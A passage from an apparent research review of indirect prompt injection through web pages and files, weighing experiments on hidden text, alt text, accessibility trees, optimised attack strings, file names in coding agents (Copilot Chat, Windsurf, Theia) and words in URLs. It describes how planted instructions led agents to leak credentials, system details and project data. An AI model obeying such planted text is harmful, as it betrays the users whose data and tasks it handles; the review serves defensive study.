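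Two anecdotes conflict on whether ChatGPT's browsing tool reads JSON-LD. In Dejan's *Does Schema Help With "AI"?*, ChatGPT said, when asked, that the tool had given it plain text and no JSON-LD. In the OpenAI forum thread *Does ChatGPT's browsing tool extract JSON-LD (schema) along with visible HTML?*, a user reports that ChatGPT's answers included email addresses and trial lengths that appeared only in JSON-LD. Neither is conclusive, and the first relies on the model's description of its own tool.

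### Live fetch or search index

The results may differ because the tests measured different kinds of reading. Writesonic told the assistants to open a page immediately, whereas Williams-Cook waited before he asked, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026). During that wait, a search crawler could have stored the JSON-LD in an index, and the assistants could have answered from that index. searchVIU warns that little can be inferred about indexes from its results.

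CarlosFerreiro (2026), in *Do LLMs actually read your schema?*, a post on the forum WebmasterWorld, argues for two such layers. He says Google and Microsoft process structured data into databases of facts well before anyone asks a question, and a model that opens a page later sees the same markup as text. He relies partly on a reported remark by Microsoft's Fabrice Canel that structured data helps the company's language models. Williams-Cook disputes that report, saying the quoted words are about a service for telling search engines about fresh content.

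Even if the two layers exist, they explain the duck page only if an index stored the raw block as text. CarlosFerreiro himself notes that Google and Bing keep the vocabulary they know and discard the rest. Every label on the duck page was invented, so an index that processed the block properly would have discarded the address.

There is evidence against that for ChatGPT. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) analysed 1,249 real answers from July. OpenAI keeps an index of each page's URL, title and a short extract, and a separate *reading cache* of whole pages converted to Markdown. RESONEO fetched 534 pages that ChatGPT had cited and compared them with their extracts. The extracts ran to about 200 characters and came from the start of the page's body, not its metadata, so they would not include an address in the head. RESONEO also found that when ChatGPT reads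 a page directly, OpenAI removes JSON-LD but keeps text hidden by styling, as in Writesonic's test.

That evidence is not conclusive, because RESONEO says its direct-read result leaves open what the index does with structured data, and it took its measurements five months after the duck test. Perplexity is harder still to judge. RESONEO found in January that Perplexity's live fetcher failed to decode compressed pages, which makes some other route more plausible in early February. But after Perplexity had indexed searchVIU's page, the only price it returned was the one inserted by a script. Google's AI Mode, after indexing, recognised the product whose price was in JSON-LD but gave no price for it.

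The index explanation is also doubtful for Gemini. Advanced Web Ranking's *Trust the Log, Not the Chatbot* argues that Gemini found searchVIU's scripted price because Google had already run the page's scripts for its index. But searchVIU reports that AI Mode had no answer on the day of the test, and attributes this to the page being too new for Google's index. Gemini's live fetcher may instead have run scripts in October 2025 and stopped by January.

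Live fetch and index do differ, but that alone does not resolve the conflict over JSON-LD. A company may run more than one converter, as the comparison of Anthropic's two fetching tools suggested, or may have changed a converter between February and March without announcing it. The positive result deserves more weight than its small size suggests, because the address appeared nowhere else and an assistant had to receive it to repeat it. The negative results show only that the assistants did not report the text in those tests. A shop's false rating in JSON-LD will usually not reach an assistant that opens the page, but a defender cannot rely on this.

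Alpar's log method could settle the matter. The test would need two pages at addresses nobody has linked to, one with real vocabulary and one with invented vocabulary. The tester would ask the assistant the same question on the first day and again after a search crawler's visit.

### How often ChatGPT opens a page, and which copy it reads

All of these tests give the assistant a link or name the page. When a user asks a general question, ChatGPT often answers without opening any pages. In RESONEO's data, the model opened 759 of the 61,332 pages listed as sources, about one in 80, and almost all of those in the slower thinking mode on paid accounts. For the rest, it had at most a title and a short extract. Text hidden deep in an unopened page therefore has little chance of reaching the model, even if the converter would have kept it.

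When ChatGPT opens a page, it may read an old copy. RESONEO's test site wrote a random fingerprint into each copy it served and logged the fingerprint. One account asked ChatGPT for a page, and 22 minutes later a second account in another country asked for the same page. The second answer contained the first account's fingerprint, and the server had received no new request. For roughly half an hour, every user gets the stored copy. The next user after that still gets the old copy while OpenAI fetches a new one in the background for later users.

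Jérôme Salomon of the search software company Oncrawl, who worked with RESONEO, found that OpenAI still served old copies of some pages more than 90 days after its robots had last visited them. ChatGPT may therefore still use a planted sentence after the site owner has deleted it.

### Twelve assistants and one hidden instruction

In June 2026, Alpar's team tested whether assistants act on what they receive, and published the results in Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*. They invented a pair of wireless earbuds and wrote a page of fake customer reviews, so anything an assistant said about the product was either taken from the page or made up.

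Each page contained a visible, unsourced claim that the battery fails after about three months. A paragraph positioned far outside the visible area included a request for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and add a code, unique to that page, to the answer. A separate marker showed whether the assistant had read the page. The team pasted the links into the ordinary chat products and asked each time what a buyer should know, without hinting at hidden text.

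| Assistant | Opened the page | Hidden instruction | Battery claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | Obeyed | Repeated as fact |
| Gemini, Qwen, ERNIE | Yes | Not obeyed | Repeated as fact |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Not obeyed | Repeated with a caveat |
| Claude, Grok, Kimi | Yes | Not obeyed; warned the user | Repeated with a caveat |
| Perplexity | Yes, twice | Not obeyed | Appeared in suggested follow-up questions |
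| ChatGPT | No | | Said it could not retrieve the page |
| Copilot, Meta AI | No | | Made up an answer |

Mistral's answer summarised the reviews sensibly, including the complaints about the battery, then added the planted praise and the code without mentioning the contradiction. The code appeared only in the hidden paragraph of Mistral's page, so no other source is plausible.

Perplexity reported on both runs that it could not retrieve the page, although the log shows that it had, and its suggested follow-up questions repeated the battery claim. Copilot and Meta AI never requested the page but answered anyway. Copilot confidently recommended a real product with a similar name, and Meta AI invented a buying guide. Without logs, an observer would have concluded that Perplexity had not read the page and might have concluded that Meta AI had. ChatGPT had opened the same team's page in the earlier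 JavaScript test, so an assistant can fetch a page on one occasion and not on another.

Eleven of the twelve assistants had a single run, and Perplexity had two. That is thin evidence of safety. Suppose that each of the eight assistants that read the page without obeying would in fact obey one time in ten. Together they had nine runs, and the chance of seeing no obedience in any of them would be

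0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

The result therefore doesn't rule out a fair amount of hidden weakness. The test also used only one instruction, worded so blatantly that Alpar calls the test a floor. A careful attacker would write something less conspicuous, which the team deliberately did not try.

The battery claim worked better than the command. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four (Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE) repeated it as fact. The claim was visible, but the model would receive a hidden one in the same form after conversion.

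Half may be an underestimate. Every page contained both the false battery claim and the hidden instruction, and the three assistants that pointed out the instruction, Claude, Grok and Kimi, also doubted the claim. Kimi told the user that a page which tries to manipulate AI summaries is not trustworthy. The instruction may have alerted these models to the claim. The team did not test a page with the false claim alone, which would show whether the three are as sceptical without the instruction.

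### Hidden text with nobody asking

In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), Martin Monperrus studied programs that visit websites without being prompted by a user's question. For 11 days in April 2026, he kept white text one pixel high on his personal web pages, instructing visiting agents to request a particular address on his server and include their name and a number identifying the text they had read. The server chose at random among three versions of the text. One imitated the formats models use to call tools, another was a plain sentence promising the author's full profile, and the third imitated a system message.

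The server logged 48 external requests. Eleven contained the number, and none contained both the number and a real name. One request had a name, "claude", but no number, and came from a visitor that identified itself as Baidu's crawler. (The totals in Monperrus's tables differ from one another by one request.)

Monperrus counts the requests that included the number as partial confirmations, and writes that GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, "executed" all three versions. The evidence supports a simpler explanation, that GPTBot collects anything resembling a web address and visits it later, with no language model involved. It left the space for its name blank or sent the placeholder unchanged, as such a program would. Monperrus draws that conclusion himself about Bytespider, ByteDance's crawler, which requested the address with stray punctuation still attached. Supplying a name requires some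 understanding of the request, and no visitor supplied both a name and the number.

The single "claude" is odd, and Monperrus suggests that Baidu's crawler might use Anthropic's model. One request is too little evidence to establish that. Any program can call itself Baidu's crawler, and he does not report checking where the requests came from.

The experiment does show that invisible text can steer crawlers. GPTBot requested the planted address three days after Monperrus put the text online, and other crawlers followed. This steering, described earlier, doesn't depend on a model obeying the text. The experiment ended early because an unknown person reported the text to the hosting company as a breach of its rules.

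### Have models outgrown hidden prompts?

In Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, the marketing consultant Myriam Jessier tells marketers that models now ignore commands in invisible text, comments and similar places. Her advice not to use such commands is sound, because in Alpar's test one assistant added the planted praise while three told the user that the page was trying to manipulate them.

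The evidence for the general claim is weak, however, and much of it is documentation from companies that sell defences. Microsoft's description of marking documents as less trustworthy applies when a developer has switched the feature on, and it does not show how often the defence works. Jessier also tried one real page containing a joke instruction of the kind described earlier in ChatGPT and Perplexity, and neither summary changed. She infers that a filter probably recognised the opening phrase. But a model may read such a line and disregard it without any filter, or an assistant may summarise the page from an index without receiving the line. She kept no server log that could distinguish these cases. She also concedes that white text still seems to work on some AI software for reviewing academic papers.

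Other tests contradict the claim as she states it. Mistral obeyed in June 2026. Small models followed up to 8% of real planted instructions in the 5,200 trials by Khodayari and colleagues, and *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) found that hidden HTML text changed the summaries written by two openly available models. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the strongest commercial models rarely follow a blunt command hidden in a page they are summarising. In these tests, nobody tried well-disguised commands on the consumer assistants or gave them a task, such as sending a message or making a purchase, in which obeying would have harmed the user.

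Even that narrower statement applies only to commands. Gemini ignored the hidden instruction about the earbuds but still made the unsupported battery fault the main point of its answer.

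## Instructions in image alt text and accessibility labels

Web standards call for alt text on almost every image, while code comments and custom HTTP headers are optional. An instruction planted in alt text therefore sits among many honest descriptions.

### What the labels are for

The HTML standard, which browser makers follow, says that replacing every image on a page with its alt text should not change the page's meaning. It suggests that writers imagine reading the page to somebody over the phone. A purely decorative image, such as a border, should have empty alt text so that screen readers skip it. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which many disability laws rely on, include text alternatives for images among their most basic requirements.

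The aria-label attribute names a button, link or other control. The kettle shop's basket button may show only a drawing of a basket, so the programmer adds the label "Add to basket" for screen readers to speak. An aria-label also overrides the words on the control. If a button shows "Buy" but its label is "Subscribe", a blind customer hears "Subscribe". To prevent this, the guidelines require the spoken name to contain the visible words.

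Alt text should replace a picture and an accessibility label should name a control, so an instruction to an AI system breaks the rules for both. Automated accessibility checks rarely catch such instructions because they mostly test whether the alt text or label exists.

### Two routes to a model

The first route is text conversion, by which alt text reached three of the six assistants in Writesonic's test. Markdown has no notation for an aria-label, so a converter will usually drop it. (Alt text can also reach a model much earlier, as a caption in training data.)

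The second route is the accessibility tree, which many browser agents read in place of the page's code or alongside a screenshot. The browser gives each element in the tree a role and a name. An image normally takes its name from its alt text. A button takes its name from its aria-label if it has one, and otherwise from the words on it. On the kettle page, the tree would contain an image named "Blue enamel kettle with a wooden handle" and a button named "Add to basket". Neither entry shows whether a sighted visitor can see the words.

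Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, describe how the accessibility tree enters the model's input in BrowserGym, an open-source framework for building web agents. BrowserGym extracts the tree from the current page and combines it with the user's goal and a list of permitted actions, such as clicking or filling in a field. The model replies with one action, BrowserGym carries it out in the browser, and the resulting page supplies the tree for the next step. A planted label that stays on the page can therefore influence the model at every step.

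### Eight hiding places on 140 pages

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (September 2025), Ishaan Verma and Arsheya Yadav tested instructions placed in alt text and aria-labels. They generated pages of familiar types, such as blogs, product listings and privacy policies, and made a clean and an attacked version of each. They give the total as 282 pages but report results for 140 attacked ones. Each attacked page had an instruction in one of eight places, chosen at random: alt text, an aria-label, the meta description, a comment, a script block, an encoded attribute, a block removed from display by styling, or a block made transparent by styling.

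They then opened every page in an automated browser and asked two models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, to write a one-paragraph summary from the full HTML and the rendered text. Because the input included the full HTML, the planted text should have reached the models whichever element held it. The experiment therefore tests only whether the models act on the text, not whether it survives fetching and conversion.

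Verma and Yadav compared the summaries of the clean and attacked versions in two ways. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the balanced version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

For example, the invented summary "the page sells a blue kettle" scores 10/12, or 0.83, against "the page offers a blue kettle", where L is 5. Against "shoppers can buy an enamel kettle here", it scores 2/13, or 0.15, because only "kettle" matches, although the meaning has hardly changed. The other measure, sentence similarity, is meant to handle such paraphrases. A small model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The score is 1 for identical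 texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Finally, the two researchers read the summaries and judged by hand whether each planted instruction had worked.

| | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ROUGE-L | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Average sentence similarity | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Instructions that worked, out of 140 | 41 (29.3%) | 22 (15.7%) |
| of these, in the meta description | 17 | 6 |
| in a comment | 12 | 7 |
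| in a transparent block | 10 | 9 |
| in a script block | 2 | 0 |
| in alt text, an aria-label, an encoded attribute or a removed block | 0 | 0 |

The last row is calculated from the paper's figures. The paper lists successes for only four hiding places, and these add up to both totals. Aria-labels and alt text therefore produced no successes, although the abstract names them as examples of places that can conceal instructions.

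### A changed summary and an obeyed order

The two similarity scores are weak evidence of whether a model obeyed the hidden instruction. A language model rarely writes the same summary twice, and Verma and Yadav do not report comparing two summaries of the same clean page, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is ordinary variation. Their pages also seem to have been hard to summarise consistently, since one model described the sample text as nonsensical business jargon. A model that warned the user about the hidden instruction would also get a lower similarity score, even though it had behaved well.

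Gemma's summaries differed from their clean versions about as much as Llama's did, but only about half as many instructions worked on Gemma. Something other than the attacks must therefore account for much of the difference in wording.

The hand count is better evidence because it included only changes that matched the instruction's intent. In the researchers' printed example, a hidden instruction to use pirate language led the model to summarise a page of customer reviews as a pirate would. The model treated a stranger's text as an order, but its summary was still roughly accurate, and it had no tools for sending messages or buying things. Getting an agent to do either would be much more serious, and the success rate for pirate summaries can't be used to estimate how often that would work.

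### Why the labels may have failed

If the eight places were equally likely, about 17 or 18 of the 140 pages had an instruction in alt text, and about as many had one in an aria-label. These samples are so small that even if instructions in alt text worked 16% of the time, about one experiment in 20 would show no successes on 17 pages. The difference from meta descriptions is still large, because Llama's 17 successes there probably account for most of the pages with an instruction in that field.

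One possible reason is that a meta description is supposed to say what the whole page is about, which is also what the models were asked to do. Alt text describes a single picture, and in HTML it sits inside an image tag, which marks it as a description.

The transparent block may have had a different advantage, because common methods of extracting text from a rendered page keep transparent words but drop words that styling removes from display. If Verma and Yadav used such a method, the models received the transparent instructions twice, once in the HTML and once as apparently normal text. That would fit the 19 successes for transparent blocks and none for blocks removed from display. The zero for alt text might also change with a converter that pulls the description out of its tag and leaves it as a bare sentence, which this experiment did not include.

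### One image in 15,387 cases

Instructions in alt text are almost absent from the open web. Khodayari and colleagues list 15,387 cases, only one of them in an image element. Their figures for aria-labels are less clear, because they sort cases by the element that carries the text. An instruction in the aria-label of a "div" would presumably be among the 2,851 "div" cases.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test set for detectors, with more examples, but its counts should be interpreted cautiously. The test set was built mostly from instructions on pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes such an agent. Of the 38,675 attacked pages, 136 (0.35%) have the instruction in alt text or an accessibility label, compared with 11,105 in an ordinary paragraph.

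That share isn't a rate for the web. The researchers kept an instruction only if it appeared in all four versions of the page, including a screenshot, and alt text normally shows up in a screenshot only when its image fails to load. When an instruction failed this check, they moved it to another part of the page and tried again, so they chose some of the placements themselves. This selection should make instructions in alt text look rarer than they are. Another 6,488 pages came from an older benchmark of invented attacks.

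Three explanations for the scarcity suggest themselves, and they are not equally good.

Poor reach is the weakest of these explanations, because headers should reach even fewer assistants than alt text does, yet half of the cases are in headers.

The phrase search explains more, but only if people write differently in alt text, because the search covered the whole page and should have caught familiar commands wherever they appeared. People may well write differently there, since alt text suits inflated descriptions such as "the safest kettle on the market", and the search could not find planted claims like that.

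Habit and incentive seem to explain most of the gap. Site operators wrote most of the instructions, and they can add a header to every page by changing a server setting, but must edit alt text image by image. Blind customers would also hear a message in alt text, but not one in a header or a comment. Writers who copy a line from elsewhere probably put it in the same place.

Someone who doesn't run the site could have a different incentive. A seller on a marketplace or a user of a social network may be able to enter an image description but not a header. Common Crawl largely misses social networks, and the single image case is weak evidence about them.

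### Attacks through the accessibility tree

Researchers who target the tree directly report far higher success rates than Verma and Yadav did. Johnson and colleagues attacked a BrowserGym agent that ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They did not write readable commands. They used an algorithm that searches for a string of characters, often meaningless to a person, that makes the model's reply as likely as possible to be the action the attacker wants. Write *y* for that action, *t* for the planted string, and *a* and *b* for the text before and after it in the model's input. The search looks for the *t* that minimises

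−[log p(y | a₁, t, b₁) + log p(y | a₂, t, b₂) + … + log p(y | aₙ, t, bₙ)]

Each term stands for a different user request. They used 25 requests for each site, because a string that works for only one request is of little use when users may ask for anything. They then tested each string on 200 requests for its site. On each of the five real websites tested, the agent carried out the attacker's action at least 83% of the time.

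In a harder test, Johnson and colleagues used eight login pages to search for a single string that would make the agent send the user's login details to a third party. The string they found worked on seven of those pages. On eleven other login pages, it obtained both the username and the password three times, and at least one of the two six times.

Two things severely limit the method in practice. The search needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't release for their commercial models, and the strings failed on two other small models. On Llama itself, the agent was more likely to resist when the user's request had one obvious next step, such as clicking a particular logo. The strings could be anywhere in the HTML that feeds the accessibility tree, so the results are about attacks through the tree more than about alt text or aria-labels in particular.

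In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested text that appears only in the accessibility tree, which Android apps supply much as web pages do. Their test app showed harmless text on the screen and placed an additional instruction only in the tree. The user asked the agent to read and summarise the visible content. The hidden instruction told it to open the phone's settings, find the build number, which identifies the installed software, and include it in the reply.

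The tests covered two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two openly available models, and distinguished three degrees of failure. In *context drift*, the agent adopts the instruction into its reasoning or plan. In an *unauthorised action*, it takes at least one step towards the attacker's goal. In a *completed attack*, it also reports the build number. Mentioning the instruction only as part of the page's content did not count as a failure. The table converts the reported rates into numbers of trials.

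| Framework and model | Context drift | Unauthorised action | Completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 31B | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 35B | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 31B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 35B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the bottom row, the attack finished in only two of five trials, but in four the agent had left the user's task and begun to act on the instruction, so a single success rate can mislead. With only five trials, two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The attack succeeded at least once in every row, which matters more than the differences between the rows.

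Hiding the text made little difference to the attack's success rate. In MobileRun, a visible instruction in a web page's terms and conditions succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with Gemma and 12 of 20 with Qwen, close to the figures for the hidden one. Across both models, the hidden attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials whether or not the agent received screenshots along with the accessibility tree. The agents could have used the screenshots to notice that the instruction was missing from the screen, but they apparently made little use of them for this.

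### Trees, screenshots and visible attacks

Other experiments suggest that the accessibility tree can make an agent safer when the attack is visible. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) compared agents that saw only screenshots with agents that also received the tree, and the tree substantially reduced attack success for nearly all of them. The researchers suspect that agents recognise an attack more easily as text than as part of a picture.

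*AdInject* (2025) placed malicious adverts on web pages and measured how often agents clicked them. GPT-4o did so in 73% of cases when given only the accessibility tree and in 94% when also given a screenshot. For Claude 3.7, the rates were 38% and 67%. All of these models are now old, but in both experiments screenshots were the riskier input when an attacker could put something eye-catching on the page.

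The comparison reverses for text that exists only in the accessibility tree, because an agent that reads only screenshots never receives it. The choice of input format therefore affects which attacks can reach an agent.

### From a few per cent to most of the time

In trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models given snapshots of the accessibility tree followed 1.1% of real instructions, compared with 40% to 95% in the Android tests. Part of the difference is that snapshots leave out many of the real instructions, whereas the Android instruction always reached the model. The Android agents were also operating a phone.

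The attacker's effort matters at least as much. Chen and colleagues tested real instructions from the web, unchanged, on seven agents and 1,024 tasks, and the instructions succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of cases. The researchers then let other models rewrite each failed instruction for up to 64 attempts, using feedback from the agent's response. The models could change an instruction's wording, formatting and place on the page. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five. The low rates for blunt text found on the web are therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do with the same channels.

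In the same test, the rewritten attacks against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of cases where the attacker wanted only a different answer, and in 8% of cases where the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81% and 29%. All seven agents were more vulnerable to attacks that sought only a different answer, though the gap was small for some of them.

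### What a defender can do with a label

Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest comparing the accessibility tree with the screenshot and flagging text that appears only in the tree. That might work for an app with an unexplained hidden element. On a web page, it would also flag nearly all accurate alt text, since a description like "Blue enamel kettle with a wooden handle" doesn't appear in the screenshot. Checking whether each description fits its picture would avoid flagging accurate alt text, but it would require running an image model on every picture.

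In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) planted text in accessibility trees and found that four simple measurements, including the added length of the input, perfectly separated attacked steps from clean ones. A detector trained on that data could therefore do well on it without recognising an instruction.

Deivasigamani and colleagues also propose that the software check, before an agent takes an action, whether the user's task requires it. Opening the phone's settings while summarising a note, for example, would need the user's confirmation. This doesn't depend on finding the text, but they have not tested it across their attacks. The agent could keep reading alt text, but the check would not stop it from repeating a false description of the kettle.

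## Instructions in file names and web addresses

An image on a web page has a file name as well as a description, and a converter that keeps one usually keeps the other. This is how image addresses reached three of the six assistants in Writesonic's test. File names also reach AI systems through folders, emails, shared drives and software projects, where few people think of them as text that could carry an instruction.

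### How a name becomes model input

Software needs a file's name to find the file, so it often passes the name on even when it leaves the contents behind.

On the web, a model sees the name of a file or page as part of an address. A search tool typically gives the model a list of results, and the model chooses which to open. Under the rule described earlier, a model using Anthropic's fetch tool must receive a page's address before it can receive the page. Words in an address can therefore reach a model that never opens the page. In RESONEO's data, ChatGPT opened only about one in 80 of the pages it listed as sources.

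Coding agents, which write and run code at a programmer's request, need to know what files a project contains. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used agents, partly by intercepting the prompts they sent to their models. Three agents put a listing of the project's folders in every prompt. The other five added one only after the model called a tool to list a folder. The listings include subfolders, so a file with instructions in its name appears even if it is deep inside a third-party component and the programmer has never opened it or doesn't know it exists.

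Email attachments and uploads work much the same way. The sender chooses the file name, and an assistant asked "What did Anna send me?" needs that name to answer. An archive contains more file names, which an agent sees as soon as it lists the contents.

A file's name has an advantage over its contents in meeting the first of the three conditions set out at the start, because the name may accompany every request, while the contents reach the model only if something opens the file.

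### How much text fits

A single file name has room for an instruction, and a short instruction can direct the model to a longer text elsewhere. Most file systems allow about 255 bytes per name, which is roughly 40 words in English, where each letter takes one byte. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually three. Each folder name in a path has its own limit, so nested folders can hold more text.

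Web addresses can be longer than file names but are harder to write in. They can't contain spaces, so browsers replace each one with the code %20, and most site owners use hyphens instead. Question marks and hash signs have special meanings, so they must also be encoded to appear as ordinary text. A Cyrillic letter becomes six characters when encoded. The domain name is stricter, with at most 63 characters between dots, normally letters, digits and hyphens.

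These changes don't stop a model from reading the words. If the kettle shop named its photo safest-kettle-on-the-market.jpg, a person and a language model would both understand the claim. The changes may matter more to anyone searching for planted text, because a search for a familiar phrase with ordinary spaces would probably miss the same phrase with hyphens or codes in it. The count by Khodayari and colleagues may therefore be too low for file names and web addresses.

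### A file name in GitHub Copilot Chat

The best-documented case is in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, a 2025 advisory from the security software company Tenable. Copilot Chat is the chat feature of GitHub's coding assistant. Tenable tested version 0.28.0 in Visual Studio Code 1.101.2 on a Mac, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the model and in agent mode, where the assistant can run commands.

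The testers put a text file in a new folder and gave it a name that asked any AI assistant reading it to open the file and follow the text inside. The name was 149 characters long, well within the length limit. The text told the assistant to run a setup script from the same folder, and the script sent a file recording the Mac's system version to an outside server. When the testers then asked an unrelated question, the assistant opened the file and ran the script. Even a greeting was enough to trigger this, because Copilot Chat added a list of the folder's files to the user's message.

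The file name only had to get the file opened. The file's contents, which had far more room, held the rest of the instructions. Tenable notes that the name entered the prompt even though Copilot Chat had escaped it, meaning it had marked special characters so that a program would not misread them. Escaping protects programs that treat certain characters as commands, but it does little here because the name was an ordinary English sentence.

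Tenable rated the flaw Medium. The method did not always work, which the company attributes to randomness in the model or to other protections, and the advisory gives no success rate. Some of the assistant's actions also needed the user's approval, but Tenable points out that a programmer approving actions quickly may not look closely, and that running a setup script is normal in many projects. The testers also tried a version without the script, in which the assistant itself sent data to an outside site. They found that an attacker who plants fewer files needs the user to approve more actions.

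Microsoft replied in October 2025 that it did not consider this a security vulnerability and that the behaviour fitted the design of Workspace Trust. This feature asks users, when they open a folder, whether they trust the people who wrote its files. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October and says in its advisory that there will be no fix.

Microsoft's position has some merit, since a folder that a user has marked as trusted can already do harm in other ways, such as by defining tasks that the editor may run. But programmers often open an unfamiliar project to ask an assistant what it does, and most would be surprised to learn that trusting the folder also means trusting its file names.

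### Windsurf, Theia and Gemini

Tenable's companion advisory, *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*, reports that the same kind of file name worked on version 1.10.7 of Windsurf, another code editor with a built-in assistant. The file contained instructions for the assistant to open an outside web page and add to its address details such as the user name, the project's folder contents and the text of the current file. Windsurf's page-reading tool did not ask the user for approval first, so one request for help getting started was enough to send the information out.

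Windsurf's developers also pointed to Workspace Trust as a partial safeguard. Tenable objected that it works by disabling the AI chat for users who answer no. Tenable suggested requiring approval for the page-reading tool, but no fix existed when it published its advisory on 14 October 2025.

Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, had a similar flaw. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names*, Theia's chat agent put file and folder names into the prompt without distinguishing them from system instructions. Combined with other chat features, this let a malicious project send data out or run commands. Those features were available even in folders the user had not marked as trusted, so asking users whether they trusted a folder would not have been enough.

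| Product | Affected version | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 0.28.0 (tested) | Medium | Microsoft does not regard it as a vulnerability; no fix planned |
| Windsurf | 1.10.7 (tested) | Medium, 4.6 out of 10 | No fix by 14 October 2025 |
| Eclipse Theia | All before 1.71.0 | High, 8.4 out of 10 | Fixed in 1.71.0 |

The Theia score comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-44688* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The Windsurf and Theia scores are each based on a published list of ratings. The two lists have the same ratings for how the attack reaches the user and differ only in the harm, which is low for Windsurf and high for Theia. The difference between Microsoft's and the Eclipse Foundation's responses is harder to explain this way, because Microsoft declined to treat a file name in the prompt as a vulnerability and the Eclipse Foundation fixed it.

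Google's Gemini assistants, like coding agents, read names. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on them through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. According to the paper, an attacker only has to send an email or invitation with a simple instruction in its subject line. When the user later asked Gemini about their messages, meetings or files, the instruction entered the conversation. Search Engine Journal reports that for shared documents the researchers put the instructions in the titles, which serve as file names in Google Drive.

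The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts, including deleting calendar events, streaming the user's video, and opening windows in a flat with connected devices. They judged that users ask for a list of recent documents less often than they ask about emails or meetings, which makes a document title a less dependable way to deliver instructions. Google calls the techniques "theoretical" in its response, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. Google also says that it had introduced confirmations for sensitive actions before the researchers published, along with stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for planted instructions.

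In each of these cases, an assistant working for a particular user, not a web crawler, read the names from that user's own project or account, where it could also use tools. A crawler collecting the shop's pages would store the same words as part of an image address or link, but it would have no task at that moment for them to divert.

### Words inside a web address

File names are visible in a folder and web addresses are visible at the top of a browser, but both work as hidden text, mainly because people don't read them. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) cites earlier research showing that many users don't reliably check the address bar, and that those who do often misread it.

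Koide and colleagues tested how well models resist text that appears only in the address. Their subject was phishing detection, in which a model looks at a page's address, code and screenshot and decides whether the page is a fake. They made copies of the login pages of ten well-known brands and left the pages unchanged. They then wrote five kinds of message into each of four parts of the address:

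10 brands × 5 messages × 4 parts = 200 test cases

Three of the five messages made false claims, such as that the site existed for security education. The other two used phrases known from attempts to make models drop their rules. All the pages were fake, and without planted text every model had identified them as fake in every trial. A separate, larger experiment put 25 messages in the page itself.

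| Model | Text in the page | Text only in the address |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 0.0% |

These rates count every case in which the model failed to label the page as phishing, including refusals and unreadable answers. That makes sense for an automatic detector, because none of these responses flags the page. But the rates overstate how often a model believed or obeyed the words, because a phrase associated with jailbreaks may have triggered a refusal instead. The two columns also use different messages, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. Still, a few hyphenated words in an address made three of the four models fail to flag phishing pages between a fifth and a third of the time.

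An agent choosing links from a list faces a related problem, because it must judge an address before it has seen the page. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) took addresses from public lists of malicious websites, added reassuring words to the subdomain, path or parameters, and measured how often each of 12 models accepted the link. Accepting a link is a weaker result than obeying an instruction, since the agent has only agreed to visit the page, but the visit exposes the model to any hidden text there.

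A small example tested Llama 3 8B 20 times on each address. The model accepted two ordinary malicious addresses in 15% and 20% of attempts, and two disguised ones in 60% and 75%. Across the full test, acceptance rates ranged from 32.9% to 99.9%, depending on the model.

The lower figure, 32.9%, is the average for GPT-3.5 Turbo after Kong and colleagues refined the disguises. When a set did badly against a model, they had another model rewrite it for up to ten rounds and kept the improved versions. Before this rewriting, the average across the ten scenarios in their results was about 14%. Most of the models are also old now. The experiment therefore shows how well reassuring words can work when someone tunes them, but it is weaker evidence of how often a current agent would fall for a first attempt.

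The words in these addresses are claims, like the false customer rating in structured data, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them.

### Links that write the user's message

Some links carry text to a model much more directly, because most major assistants accept a web address that contains a prompt. Clicking the link opens the assistant with the message already filled in. The feature has legitimate uses, such as a button that asks an assistant to summarise an article.

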